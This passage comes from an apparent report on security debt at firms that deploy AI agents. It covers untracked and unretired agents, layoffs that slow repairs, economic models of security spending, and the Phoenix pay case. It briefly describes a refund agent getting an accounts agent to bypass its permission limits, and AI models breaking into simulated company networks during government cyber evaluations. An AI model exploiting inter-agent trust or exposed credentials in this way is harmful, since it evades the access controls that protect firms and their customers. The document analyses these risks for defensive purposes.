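The departures increase the stock of unfixed weaknesses by a third but double the time it takes to clear, because the firm has more to repair and works more slowly.

With its experienced staff, the firm could stop unfixed weaknesses from accumulating by removing half of all weaknesses before launch, or by launching ten agents a quarter instead of 20. It would have to remove two-thirds before launch if it didn't have those staff.

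The count gives every weakness equal weight, but a credential with full access to the payment system is worse than a hundred incomplete logs. A firm that repairs its worst weaknesses first could therefore become safer even as the total rises.

### Why debt can grow faster than the number of agents

In the example, the firm always has one and a half weaknesses per agent. In a real firm, agents come to depend on one another, and some weaknesses lie in the connections between them. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs and 160 agents form 12,720, so the number of pairs grows 67-fold when the number of agents grows eightfold. Most pairs never exchange anything, and if each agent calls only three others, the number of connections grows no faster than the number of agents. If a firm lets any agent call any other, the growth is closer to that of the possible pairs.

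Connecting agents can let them bypass limits that work well for each agent separately. A refund agent that can't change a customer's bank details might ask the accounts agent to do it, and the accounts agent might comply because the request comes from inside the firm. Checking only the refund agent's access would not reveal the problem.

In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it. Venkata was describing a single agent. If those further actions are requests to other agents, the firm has to trace and reverse the mistake in several systems.

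Shared credentials make existing weaknesses harder to repair. To restrict what a key to the customer database can access, an engineer has to find out what every agent that uses it needs. If that takes a day per agent, a key shared by ten agents takes ten days, although it would still be only one item on a list of weaknesses. The engineer might also overlook an agent and cut it off from data it needs, which is a good reason not to restrict the key.

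People also build their work around access that an agent should never have had. For example, the refund agent might be able to read the whole customer table, and the marketing department might start using it to produce a weekly list of customers who complained twice. An engineer could have removed the extra access in the first week without anyone noticing, but a year later the engineer has to persuade marketing to give up its list or build another way to produce it.

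### Agents nobody knows about or retires

A firm can't fix weaknesses in an agent it doesn't know it has. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of organizations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. These answers describe agents that had already been found, so they don't support the press release's headline that 82% "have" unknown agents. Still, the repeated discoveries suggest that a single search often misses some agents.

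The survey polled 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, and at least half were highly confident even though they had recently found one they didn't know about. Their confidence may still be justified, since a firm that searches well will find more agents. Only 47% of security executives in the Okta survey were confident that they could identify all their agents.

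Unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on platforms for building custom assistants (47%). Many probably had innocent origins. The Cloud Security Alliance describes agents that arrive as a plugin, a new feature in software the firm already uses, or a quick script that gains access to several systems. An employee who turns on such a feature may not think of it as deploying an agent, and so have no reason to request a security review.

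Known agents can also remain in place after their work has ended. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the permissions and credentials these agents keep "retirement debt." Only 21% of the organizations had a formal process for retiring agents. According to Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026), 59% documented their agents' purposes and 68% reviewed permissions, but only about a fifth were confident that they retired agents.

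Firms apparently take more care when they launch an agent than when they retire it. At launch, somebody wants the agent to work and will chase the necessary approvals. Once its project ends, the idle agent costs almost nothing to keep, and nobody is waiting for it to be shut down. The lack of a formal process does not prove that old agents remain, because a small firm might switch them off without one. But Okta found that 20% of organizations left the management of agents to whichever team had deployed them, case by case. If a firm lays off that team, it may lose the only people who know the agent exists.

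An idle agent's key still works, and an attacker may find it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases the models got in by basic means, including exposed credentials.

Retiring an agent may be the cheapest repair, because it closes all of the agent's weaknesses at once. If the firm in the example also retired five agents a quarter, each with all three of its weaknesses still unfixed, its debt would grow by 15 weaknesses a quarter instead of 30.

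### Why layoffs make repairs more expensive

To replace the refund agent's key to the whole customer table with a narrower one, an engineer first has to learn what the agent uses the wider access for. This may take longer than building the new key.

An experienced refund clerk might know that every January the agent has to look up a second account to settle disputes over gift cards. If the clerk has left, the engineer has to infer this from the logs, which often omit the reason for an action. Three months of summer logs would not show these lookups. The engineer can spend longer investigating, or narrow the key's permissions and wait for complaints in January.

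A firm can make its security repairs more expensive by cutting jobs outside the security team, such as the clerk's.

Cuts to security staff have a more direct effect. CERIAS argues that an analyst who can pick a real intrusion out of a flood of alerts has valuable judgment, and that firms discover they need it only after losing it. About 514,000 cybersecurity jobs are unfilled in the United States, so replacing such an analyst may also be expensive.

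The assumption that repairs take 50% longer is only an illustration. Surveys of layoffs give some idea of how often firms lose important skills, but not of how much slower their security repairs become.

In February 2026 the outplacement firm Careerminds surveyed 600 human-resources professionals whose organizations had made layoffs in the previous year. *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports that 32.9% had lost critical skills and expertise, 28.1% said that the remaining staff could not fill the gap, and 54.6% found that AI needed more human oversight than they had expected.

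Among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. About 52% rehired within six months. For 30.9% of organizations, rehiring cost more than the cuts had saved, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% saved money overall. A heading on the Careerminds page says that 75% found that the cuts cost more than they saved, which wrongly counts those that broke even. Careerminds sells workforce-planning services, so it benefits if employers regret their layoffs.

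Rehiring is much less common in payroll data. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) describes how Visier, a workforce-data company, analyzed data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. About 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to their former employer, a rate that had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen.

Both results can be right, because Careerminds asked about roles and Visier tracked people. If so, firms mostly fill the old jobs with new people. This restores the hours available for repairs, but the new employees don't know why the refund agent needs a second account in January. They can learn it eventually, though it takes time and they make mistakes along the way.

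### Three firms that reversed course

Three well-known reversals show that firms can misjudge which skills they need. They concern customer service and product quality, and accounts of them report no security breach.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But according to an Australian Financial Review report cited by the Augusta-Margaret River Times, calls were rising, and managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones.

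The bank reversed the decision the following month, after pressure from the Finance Sector Union. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologized and let the employees keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy. Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, reports a later round of job cuts that followed the loss of about 300 roles, though automation directly affected only six of the positions at Bankwest, the bank's subsidiary in Western Australia.

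The payments company Klarna reduced its staff partly by not hiring for more than a year, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). In 2024 it announced that AI was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna's change of plan was limited. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "still AI-first" and would not replace employees who left, except by taking on freelance customer-service agents.

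Ford's experience is more directly about repair, because the company needed experienced people to correct its AI tools. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that over three years Ford brought in veterans to train junior staff, reprogram ineffective tools and run compulsory weekly design reviews. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had mistakenly expected AI and its existing design requirements to produce a high-quality product on their own. Quartz (2026), citing the BBC, notes that many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge.

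It is unclear whether any of those engineers left because of AI, and Ford did not simply rehire people it had dismissed. The company said it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", according to a statement quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. It also kept its AI tools, including more than 1,000 cameras that inspect parts on the assembly line.

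Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality. The veterans may deserve much of the credit, but Ford had also reorganized its engineering, manufacturing and supply teams in 2023. Ford kept paying for the earlier problems after it began fixing them. Recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and Rogelberg reports that it still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026.

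Commonwealth Bank had more calls than its staff could answer and Ford had recalls, both fairly clear signs that something was wrong. A firm that loses the people who understand its agents' permissions may see no sign until an attacker uses one of those permissions, so it has less reason to reverse the job cuts in time.

### How cheaper attacks bring losses forward

Many weaknesses cause no loss for years because no attacker makes the effort to look for them, and AI reduces that effort. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than the small, weakly defended one that a model first defeated in April, and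 the testers had not planted a way in.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median cost of a successful attack was $168 with the newer model and $429 with the older one. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The network had automated protection but no defenders to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that apply to public use of the models. The $168 figure is not yet the cost of breaking into an ordinary firm, because a criminal would have to get around those safeguards or use another model.

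If each of the firm's 240 weaknesses has a 0.1% chance of exploitation per quarter, the firm can expect a successful attack about once a year. If cheaper attacks triple that chance and the number of weaknesses stays the same, it can expect one about every four months.

Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) see old weaknesses as the main problem. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said attackers can now find and exploit, on a large scale, vulnerabilities that organizations have "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes organizations' exposure to "tech on the cheap". This criticism concerns underinvestment in technology in general, not firms that replaced workers with agents.

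In September Martin wrote that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 24 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that AI was lowering attackers' costs and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Some of these attackers might have struck anyway with older tools, so the rise in AI-assisted attacks may be larger than the rise in attacks overall.

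### Whether AI can repair the debt as fast

AI also helps defenders. Horne said it was enabling people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". Large technology providers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

A firm with few security staff benefits from this work without doing most of it. If the flaw is in software the firm buys, the supplier writes the repair and the firm only has to install it. If the supplier also runs the software, the firm may not have to do anything. For this kind of weakness, AI could help a small firm more than it hurts, if the firm installs updates before attackers can exploit the flaws those updates fix.

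No supplier can send an update that removes the refund agent's unnecessary permissions, because only the firm knows which ones are unnecessary. AI can propose a narrower set, but somebody has to decide whether it is safe to apply. Dave Chismon of the NCSC pointed out that an attacker may lose nothing from a failed attempt, whereas a faulty repair can take down the system it was meant to protect. In comments reported by Martin, he said that a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He added that some directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched repair.

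The firm that lost its experienced staff has 300 hours a quarter for repairs, and each repair takes 15 hours, so it makes 20. Suppose AI eliminates the five hours spent writing each repair, but staff still need ten hours to work out what depends on the access and to check that nothing breaks. The firm now makes 30 repairs a quarter, which only returns it to its rate before the departures. After a year it has 440 weaknesses, about 8% fewer than the 480 it would have had without AI.

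If cheaper attacks triple the chance that each weakness is exploited over the same year, an 8% reduction in weaknesses does little to offset the added risk. The firm would have to remove two-thirds of its weaknesses to keep its expected number of successful attacks the same. Even faster repairs reduce the number of weaknesses gradually, so they can't quickly offset an increase in risk that affects every existing weakness at once.

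If AI could also do most of the checking, cutting each repair to three hours, the same staff could make 100 repairs a quarter. The firm would then clear all 320 weaknesses in two years, even while launching 20 new agents a quarter. Chismon thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of making autonomous defense safe enough for such use. For now, AI probably raises the risk more than it reduces it for a firm with many weak agents of its own and few people to approve repairs. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the NCSC's account, neither of which includes measurements from such firms.

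Some repairs need less checking than others. The NCSC advises organizations to judge the risk of automating a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disabling the key of an agent that has been inactive for six months is low-risk by most of these criteria. AI could search the logs for such agents and suspend their keys, and staff could restore any key that turned out to be needed later.

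## Why firms spend too little on security

Some weaknesses are not worth fixing. If a repair costs a firm $50,000 and saves it $20,000 in expected losses, leaving the weakness alone is the better decision, even if an attacker later finds it. So to tell whether a firm spends too little on security, we first need to know how much it should spend. That amount depends on who bears the loss, and the simplest case is a firm that bears all of it.

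### What a firm should spend if it bears every loss

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modeled how much such a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on protection. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attempts one. The expected loss is therefore v × L. If the firm spends z, the probability of success falls from v to S(z), and the firm gains

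net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

It should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose L is $400,000, an attack on the unprotected list would certainly succeed, and spending z reduces the probability of success to 1 / (1 + z/100,000). The first $100,000 halves the probability and reduces the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would cut the probability from a half to a third, reducing the expected loss by only about $67,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss without protection. A firm that spends this amount still faces a 50% chance that an attack succeeds, so a breach is poor evidence that the firm underspent.

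Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for S(z):

v / (gz + 1)^b and v^(gz + 1)

In a function of the form v / (gz + 1)^b, g and b measure how effective the spending is, and b is at least 1. For this function, the best spending is never more than (b/(b + 1))^(b + 1) of the expected loss. That limit is 25% when b is 1, as in the example, and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as b grows. The other family also has a limit of about 37%. This figure is a maximum, though people sometimes quote it as a budget rule, and the best amount is much lower for many of these functions.

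The ceiling depends on several conditions. The firm has to be neutral toward risk, so that it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $100,000. The loss can't be catastrophic, and protection must have no fixed costs, so that even a little spending helps a little. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for other functions, and later work found that under looser conditions the best level of spending can reach the entire expected loss.

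The security review in the hypothetical launch does not meet the condition about fixed costs, because $975,000 of its $1,075,000 cost is a fixed cost from the delay. Without the review, the expected loss over three years is $1.8 million, and 37% of that is about $660,000. The review is worth doing for a firm that bears every loss, but a manager who treated 37% as a rule of thumb would reject it. Gordon and Loeb point out that a fixed cost raises the ceiling by the same amount, here to about $1.64 million.

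Their model also gives a reason to leave very exposed systems undefended. If the probability of a breach takes the form v^(gz + 1), highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. When L is $400,000 and g is 1/100,000, security spending pays only if v is between about 10% and 70%. An agent that reads strangers' messages and holds an administrator's key may well be above that range. If it is, the firm should narrow the agent's access or switch it off, because more monitoring would cost more than it saved.

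### When better AI leads a firm to deploy less

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm takes its exposure as given. A firm that deploys agents determines much of its exposure by choosing how many to deploy and how much access to give them. Choi models these choices together with how much the firm spends on defense.

As in Choi's damage formula, λ is severity, α is deployment and θ is capability. In the basic version, authority exposure equals capability, so the damage from a breach is λαθ. The firm maximizes

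profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Readiness, μ, includes changes such as reorganized workflows, which make AI more productive without making a breach worse. The cost of disruption, α²/2, grows faster than deployment, α. The firm spends d on defense, and the probability of a breach is α/(α + d). Wider deployment raises this probability by giving attackers more ways in, and spending on defense lowers it.

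For any given deployment, another unit of defense costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². The firm should buy defense until the two are equal, which happens at

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

If λθ is 1 or less, the firm should buy no defense. Otherwise, the breach probability is 1/√(λθ). This probability doesn't depend on how widely the firm deploys, because a firm that deploys twice as widely also buys twice as much defense.

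Each unit of deployment therefore costs the firm √(λθ) in expected losses and √(λθ) − 1 in defense. Setting these costs against the productivity gain gives the best deployment:

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

With readiness and severity both equal to 4, the results are as follows. The units are arbitrary.

| | Capability 1 | Capability 4 | Capability 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment if breaches were impossible | 5 | 8 | 13 |
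| Best deployment | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spending on defense | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Breach probability | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| Expected loss | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Profit | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, each unit of deployment produces 3 more, but its security cost rises by 4, from 3 to 7, so the firm halves its deployment. Choi calls this fall in deployment the deployment paradox. It occurs whenever severity is above 1 and capability is below severity. When capability rises from 4 to 9, each unit produces 5 more and its security cost rises by only 4, so deployment recovers.

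A firm in this position may also refuse a better system. If its current system has capability 1, it would turn down a free upgrade to capability 4 because its profit would fall from 2 to 0.5. It would accept an upgrade only if the new system's capability exceeded 9.

The whole effect comes from the assumption that more capable systems get more access. If least privilege held authority exposure at 1, the security cost would stay at 3 per unit. The best deployment would then be 2, 5 and 10 at the three capability levels, with profits of 2, 12.5 and 50. In this model, limiting access makes better AI profitable, so a firm that skips that step to save money gives up larger savings later.

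These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 50% breach probability applies only to the additional exposure AI creates, and doesn't mean that half of such firms would suffer a breach. The table's severity of 4 is high. When Choi set severity for four industries by scaling IBM's average breach costs, retail came out at 0.71 and healthcare at 2. At the same capability and readiness, a retailer's best deployment was 2.62 and a healthcare firm's was 1, compared with 4 if breaches were impossible. Choi presents the industry results as illustrations too. No existing dataset records how much authority firms give AI systems as the systems become more capable.

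### Adding wages to the model

Choi's model does not include wages, but this report adds them with a simple extension. If each unit of deployment also saves 2 in wages, the firm makes the same choices as if readiness had risen from 4 to 6. At capability 1, the best deployment rises from 2 to 4 and the expected loss from 4 to 8. The breach probability stays at 50% because the firm also doubles its spending on defense.

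So the wage saving leads the firm to take a bigger risk, but not to neglect security. Its profit rises from 2 to 8, and it pays for every loss itself. This is a problem for the simplest wage argument, that firms neglect security just because agents save them money.

The result changes if defense takes time. Choi measures defense only in money, but in the hypothetical launch, most of the review's cost came from delay. Suppose forgone savings double the price of defense from 1 to 2. The firm then buys about 0.4 units of defense per unit of deployment, down from one, and the breach probability rises from 50% to 71%. Its expected loss rises from 8 to about 9.5, even though it deploys a little less (3.3 instead of 4).

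The doubled price is an arbitrary choice, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it. In this extended model, a wage saving leads a firm to defend each agent less only if security work delays the saving. A firm that could review its agents without postponing their launch would not have this reason to defend them less.

### Rational security debt

In the basic model, severity is fixed. In an extension, Choi lets the firm reduce it, for example by separating databases or narrowing permissions, at a cost of

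k × (reduction in λ)² / 2

Because the reduction is squared, each further repair costs more than the one before. This seems realistic, since a firm can start with the easiest repairs. It stops when the next repair would cost more than it adds to profit:

k × (reduction in λ) = α × √(θ/λ)

When k is 2, capability is 1 and readiness is 4, the firm reduces severity only from 4 to about 3.36. It leaves the remaining weaknesses in place even though fixing any of them would have some value. Choi calls this rational security debt and attributes it to the cost of reorganizing a firm, not to short-sighted managers.

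The repairs make each unit of deployment safer, so the firm raises deployment from 2 to about 2.3. This more than offsets the added safety, and the firm's expected loss rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.3.

In this version, wage savings encourage repair. If they raise readiness from 4 to 6, the firm reduces severity to about 2.44, because safer deployment is worth more to a firm that deploys more. But the job cuts that produce the savings can also make repairs more expensive. If they raise k by 50%, to 3, severity falls only to about 3.17, and most of the extra repair disappears.

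A firm that bears every loss can have a good deal of security debt without making a mistake. An auditor who finds 240 weaknesses therefore can't tell from the number alone whether the firm neglected them or correctly decided that they were too expensive to fix.

### When a partner's weakness becomes the firm's own

Firms also bear losses that other firms cause. Suppose the online shop's agent exchanges orders with a delivery company's agent. A successful attack would cost either firm 100. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct attack and a further 20% chance that an attacker reaches its partner through it. Protection costs 18 and stops direct attacks, but not attacks that come through the partner. A second attack on the same firm adds no further loss.

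Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analyzed this type of game. With these numbers, each firm's expected cost depends on what both firms do:

| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | 18 | 38 |
| Firm does not protect | 20 | 36 |

If the partner protects, the firm should too, because it then pays 18 instead of 20. If the partner doesn't, the firm shouldn't either, because it then pays 36 instead of 38. Both outcomes are stable, even though each firm pays twice as much when neither protects.

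A firm gains less from protecting itself when its partner is careless. Stopping direct attacks saves the firm 20 if it faces no other risk. If an attacker can also get in through the partner, the saving falls by one-fifth to 16, because some of the loss would have happened anyway. Protection then costs more than it saves.

Forgone wage savings could determine whether firms buy protection. If protection itself costs 15, each firm buys it whatever its partner does. If installing it also delays the agent and the firm loses 3 in wage savings, the total cost is 18, and each firm buys protection only if it expects the other to. If the delay costs 7, the total is 22 and neither firm buys protection, though both would be better off paying 22 than 36.

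Kunreuther and Heal began with airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also carries bags from other airlines' flights. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London. A bomb can explode only once, however, while an intruder in a computer network can go on to attack every machine. For a network of n firms, with a direct risk p and a contagion risk q, protection is worth

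p × L × (1 − q)^(n − 1)

to a firm that expects nobody else to protect. With the numbers above, that is 16 for two firms, about 8 for five and less than 3 for ten. A firm whose agents deal with those of many careless partners has very little reason to be careful itself.

The same firms could also all settle on protection, since it is worth 20 to each if the rest have it. Two real firms would probably discuss protection and agree to it in a contract, which the players in this game can't do. The pessimistic outcome is more plausible when a firm has many partners or can't check whether they have kept their promises.

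Firms are also connected when they share a supplier. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in their own name, argue that when many firms' agents run on the same underlying model, one fault can affect all of them at once, however many agents there are. In their economic model, firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far a failure can spread. They chose their numbers for illustration, so the size of the shortfall in practice is unknown.

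### When customers bear part of the loss

A breach can also harm people who have no say in the firm's security. If the firm with the $400,000 customer list bears only 60% of the loss, the best amount for it to spend for its own benefit falls from $100,000 to about $55,000. An attack then succeeds 65% of the time instead of 50%. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) extended the original model to such cases in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. They found that counting outsiders' losses raises the best spending by at most 37% of those losses. In this example, the best spending rises by $45,000, which is 28% of the $160,000 that outsiders can expect to lose.

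Choi's model shows a larger effect, because the firm also decides how widely to deploy. Let e be the harm to outsiders as a share of the firm's own loss. The best deployment for everyone together is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√((1 + e)λθ)

At capability 9, with readiness and severity still at 4, the firm chooses a deployment of 2. If outsiders suffer an additional 25%, the best deployment for the firm and outsiders together is only about 0.58. At 2, the firm makes a profit of 2 while outsiders lose 3, so together they would be better off if the firm deployed no AI.

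Fairly small outside harm has a large effect because the firm's margin is thin. Each unit of deployment produces 13 before the cost of disruption, and defense and the firm's own losses already take up 11 of that. At capability 1 the margin is wider, and the same 25% outside harm lowers the best deployment only from 2 to about 1.5. In the hypothetical launch, outsiders bore 40% of the loss, or two-thirds as much as the firm. The best deployment at capability 9 would be zero with that much outside harm.

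The firm errs mainly by deploying too widely. It spends 5 on defense for each unit of deployment, when about 5.7 would be best for everyone. Its total spending on defense is 10, three times what it would need at the best level of deployment. A firm can therefore have a large security budget and still have too little security, because it may be defending agents it should not have deployed. If a regulator could limit deployment but not influence defense, the best limit would be 0.5, slightly below the best level of deployment, to compensate for the weaker defense.

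At capability 1, a wage saving of 2 per unit raises outsiders' expected loss from 1 to 2, while the firm keeps all of the additional profit. Unverified output has a similar effect.

The supplier of an agent can have the same incentive to underspend on security as the firm that uses it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a person who lets an agent operate an account on an online platform. In the model, if the platform can't refuse the agent, the supplier spends too little on safety because the platform and other users bear some of the harm. But if the platform can refuse agents freely, suppliers and users invest less in useful automation.

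### When the person guarding a system does not suffer

In the models so far, the firm acts as one person. Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one who suffers from the failure. This separation can occur within a firm as well as between a firm and its customers.

Anderson and Moore's best-known example concerns bank fraud. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless it could show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks usually got away with claiming that their cash machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Still, British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

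The two countries differed in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that the liability rule was responsible. But the comparison does show why a security budget is a poor measure of care, since a shortage of money apparently wasn't the British banks' problem. A shop could similarly buy an expensive system to monitor its refund agent and then dismiss customers who report the agent's mistakes.

Anderson and Moore also describe the economist Hal Varian's observation about antivirus software. A computer owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping the hard disk. Around 2000, though, a typical virus used the computer to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft, and the owner had little reason to pay to prevent that. An attacker who takes over the shop's agent may likewise use it to send fraudulent messages to other firms, which would cost the shop almost nothing.

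Varian also modeled systems whose security depends on several people. If it depends on their combined effort, the person with the most to gain does the work and the others benefit without contributing. If it depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain determines the result, and the system becomes less reliable as more people join. Connected AI agents probably resemble the weakest-link case, because an attacker needs only one way in. The department that cares least about security could then determine how safe the others are.

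### When buyers cannot see the difference

Customers could reward careful firms with their business, but only if they knew which firms were careful. Anderson and Moore apply the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Suppose a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which cars are good. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car would accept it. Only the bad cars remain on sale, and the price falls to about $1,000.

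Software buyers have the same difficulty. A supplier can say its product is secure, but buyers have no reason to believe it, so they won't pay extra for security and the supplier has little reason to provide it. Often the supplier doesn't know how secure the product is either. Buyers can see new features and an early release date, both of which take time away from testing. Anderson and Moore describe the resulting attitude as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

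A firm that deploys agents can't easily tell which supplier's agent best resists hostile instructions, and its own customers can't tell how much access the agent has. Suppose a shop spends an extra $1 per order on checking refunds and narrowing its agent's permissions. If it raises its prices to cover the dollar, customers see the higher price but not the added security. A competitor that skips these precautions and has also replaced its refund team can use the wage savings to cut prices further, so the careful shop may eventually have to drop its precautions to survive.

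The used-car example exaggerates the problem in some respects. Large business customers can inspect a supplier's security or demand audit reports, and a firm with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a breach. Certificates could help smaller buyers, but they can also mislead. Anderson and Moore cite Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large company, because dubious sites had more to gain from a certificate.

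### Why caution and overdeployment can coexist

Choi's model predicts that firms will be cautious where losses are high. This is partly compatible with surveys in which firms give agents more access than they need and managers feel pressure to approve AI they consider unsafe, because a firm can hold back and still deploy too much. At capability 9, the firm in the model deploys 2, far below the 13 it would choose if breaches were impossible but far above the 0.58 that would be best for everyone. A manager at such a firm could truthfully report that security concerns had slowed the company down.

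But in Choi's model, a firm that harms no outsiders never deploys more than is good for everyone. To explain overdeployment, one has to assume that outsiders bear part of the loss, that the firm misjudges the risk, or that managers' incentives differ from the firm's.

Misjudging risk can do considerable damage even if the firm bears every loss. Suppose severity is 4, as before, but the firm believes it is 2.25. At capability 1, it deploys more AI (3 instead of 2) and spends less on defense (1.5 instead of 2). It expects a profit of 4.5 but makes 1, half of what it could have made with the right estimate. The survey for Cequence gives some reason to suspect errors like this, because respondents appeared overconfident. Firms can also overestimate risk, and would then deploy too little.

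A manager's private incentives can produce much the same result without any error. A manager who plans to change jobs in a year or two, for example, might count all of the gains from deployment but only half of the losses, and so choose as if severity were 2. Deployment then rises to about 3.2, and the firm's profit falls from 2 to about 0.5. The shareholders bear this loss, so making the firm pay for harm to customers would not be enough to prevent it. Gordon and Loeb note that their model omits conflicts between senior managers and security chiefs.

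Competition might also lead firms to spend too little on security. The firm in Choi's model has no rivals, but Choi notes that a firm might adopt a more capable system, even if it would reduce profits, if its competitors were adopting one. This is a conjecture that Choi leaves to future work.

Any firm that holds customers' data can cause losses it doesn't fully pay for. This explanation for underspending on security needs the fewest assumptions, because it would lead a firm to spend too little even if its managers were honest and well informed. How much the firm underspends depends on how much of the loss it avoids paying, which liability rules and insurance can change.

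The explanations also lead to different predictions. If the main cause is that the harm falls on people outside the firm, agents should have the most excess access at firms whose customers would bear most of the harm from a breach. If firms misjudge the risk, they should tighten access after a breach at a similar company, even though their own liability hasn't changed. If managers' incentives are the cause, access should be wider where bonuses depend on this year's savings. To test these predictions, researchers would need to know what access each firm's agents have and how much their work requires, which the surveys of AI agents mostly don't measure.

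## Three government systems that cut human work to save money

Surveys of AI agents rarely show why managers launched an agent when they did. Government auditors and public inquiries have documented the reasons for launching older automated systems, because they can obtain officials' emails, budgets and test results. Canada's Phoenix pay system, Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt were not AI agents, but all three handed human work to software to save money, and all failed badly. Phoenix is the most useful comparison because auditors documented security weaknesses that its managers knew about and accepted at launch.

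### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The government expected to save about $70 million a year (in Canadian dollars) from the 2016–17 fiscal year, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The whole initiative had a budget of $310 million, which the expected savings would have covered in about four and a half years.

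Most of the saving depended on needing fewer pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. The government eliminated about 1,200 pay advisor positions in 46 departments and agencies. It created 550 positions at a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, but only 460 were for pay advisors. Many of the old advisors did not move to Miramichi, so many of the staff there were new to the job.

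For the plan to work, each advisor had to handle more than twice as many employees' pay files as before:

| | Files per advisor | Files 460 advisors could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Before centralization | 184 | About 85,000 |
| Expected after centralization | 200 | 92,000 |
| Actual, July 2015 | 150 | 69,000 |
| Expected with Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 |

The advisors had become slower, which the auditors attribute largely to a lack of training and experience. At 150 files each, the 184,000 files would have needed about 1,230 advisors, roughly as many as the government had just eliminated. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, knew the July 2015 figure seven months before launch. It did not hire more advisors or revise the expected saving, and it still planned to send Miramichi the other 92,000 files.

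Before Phoenix went live, outstanding pay requests at the Pay Centre in Miramichi had already risen from about 41,800 in January 2015 to 95,600 a year later, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). Some of the increase came from departments that were still transferring their work to the centre, so it doesn't show the effect of the job cuts alone.

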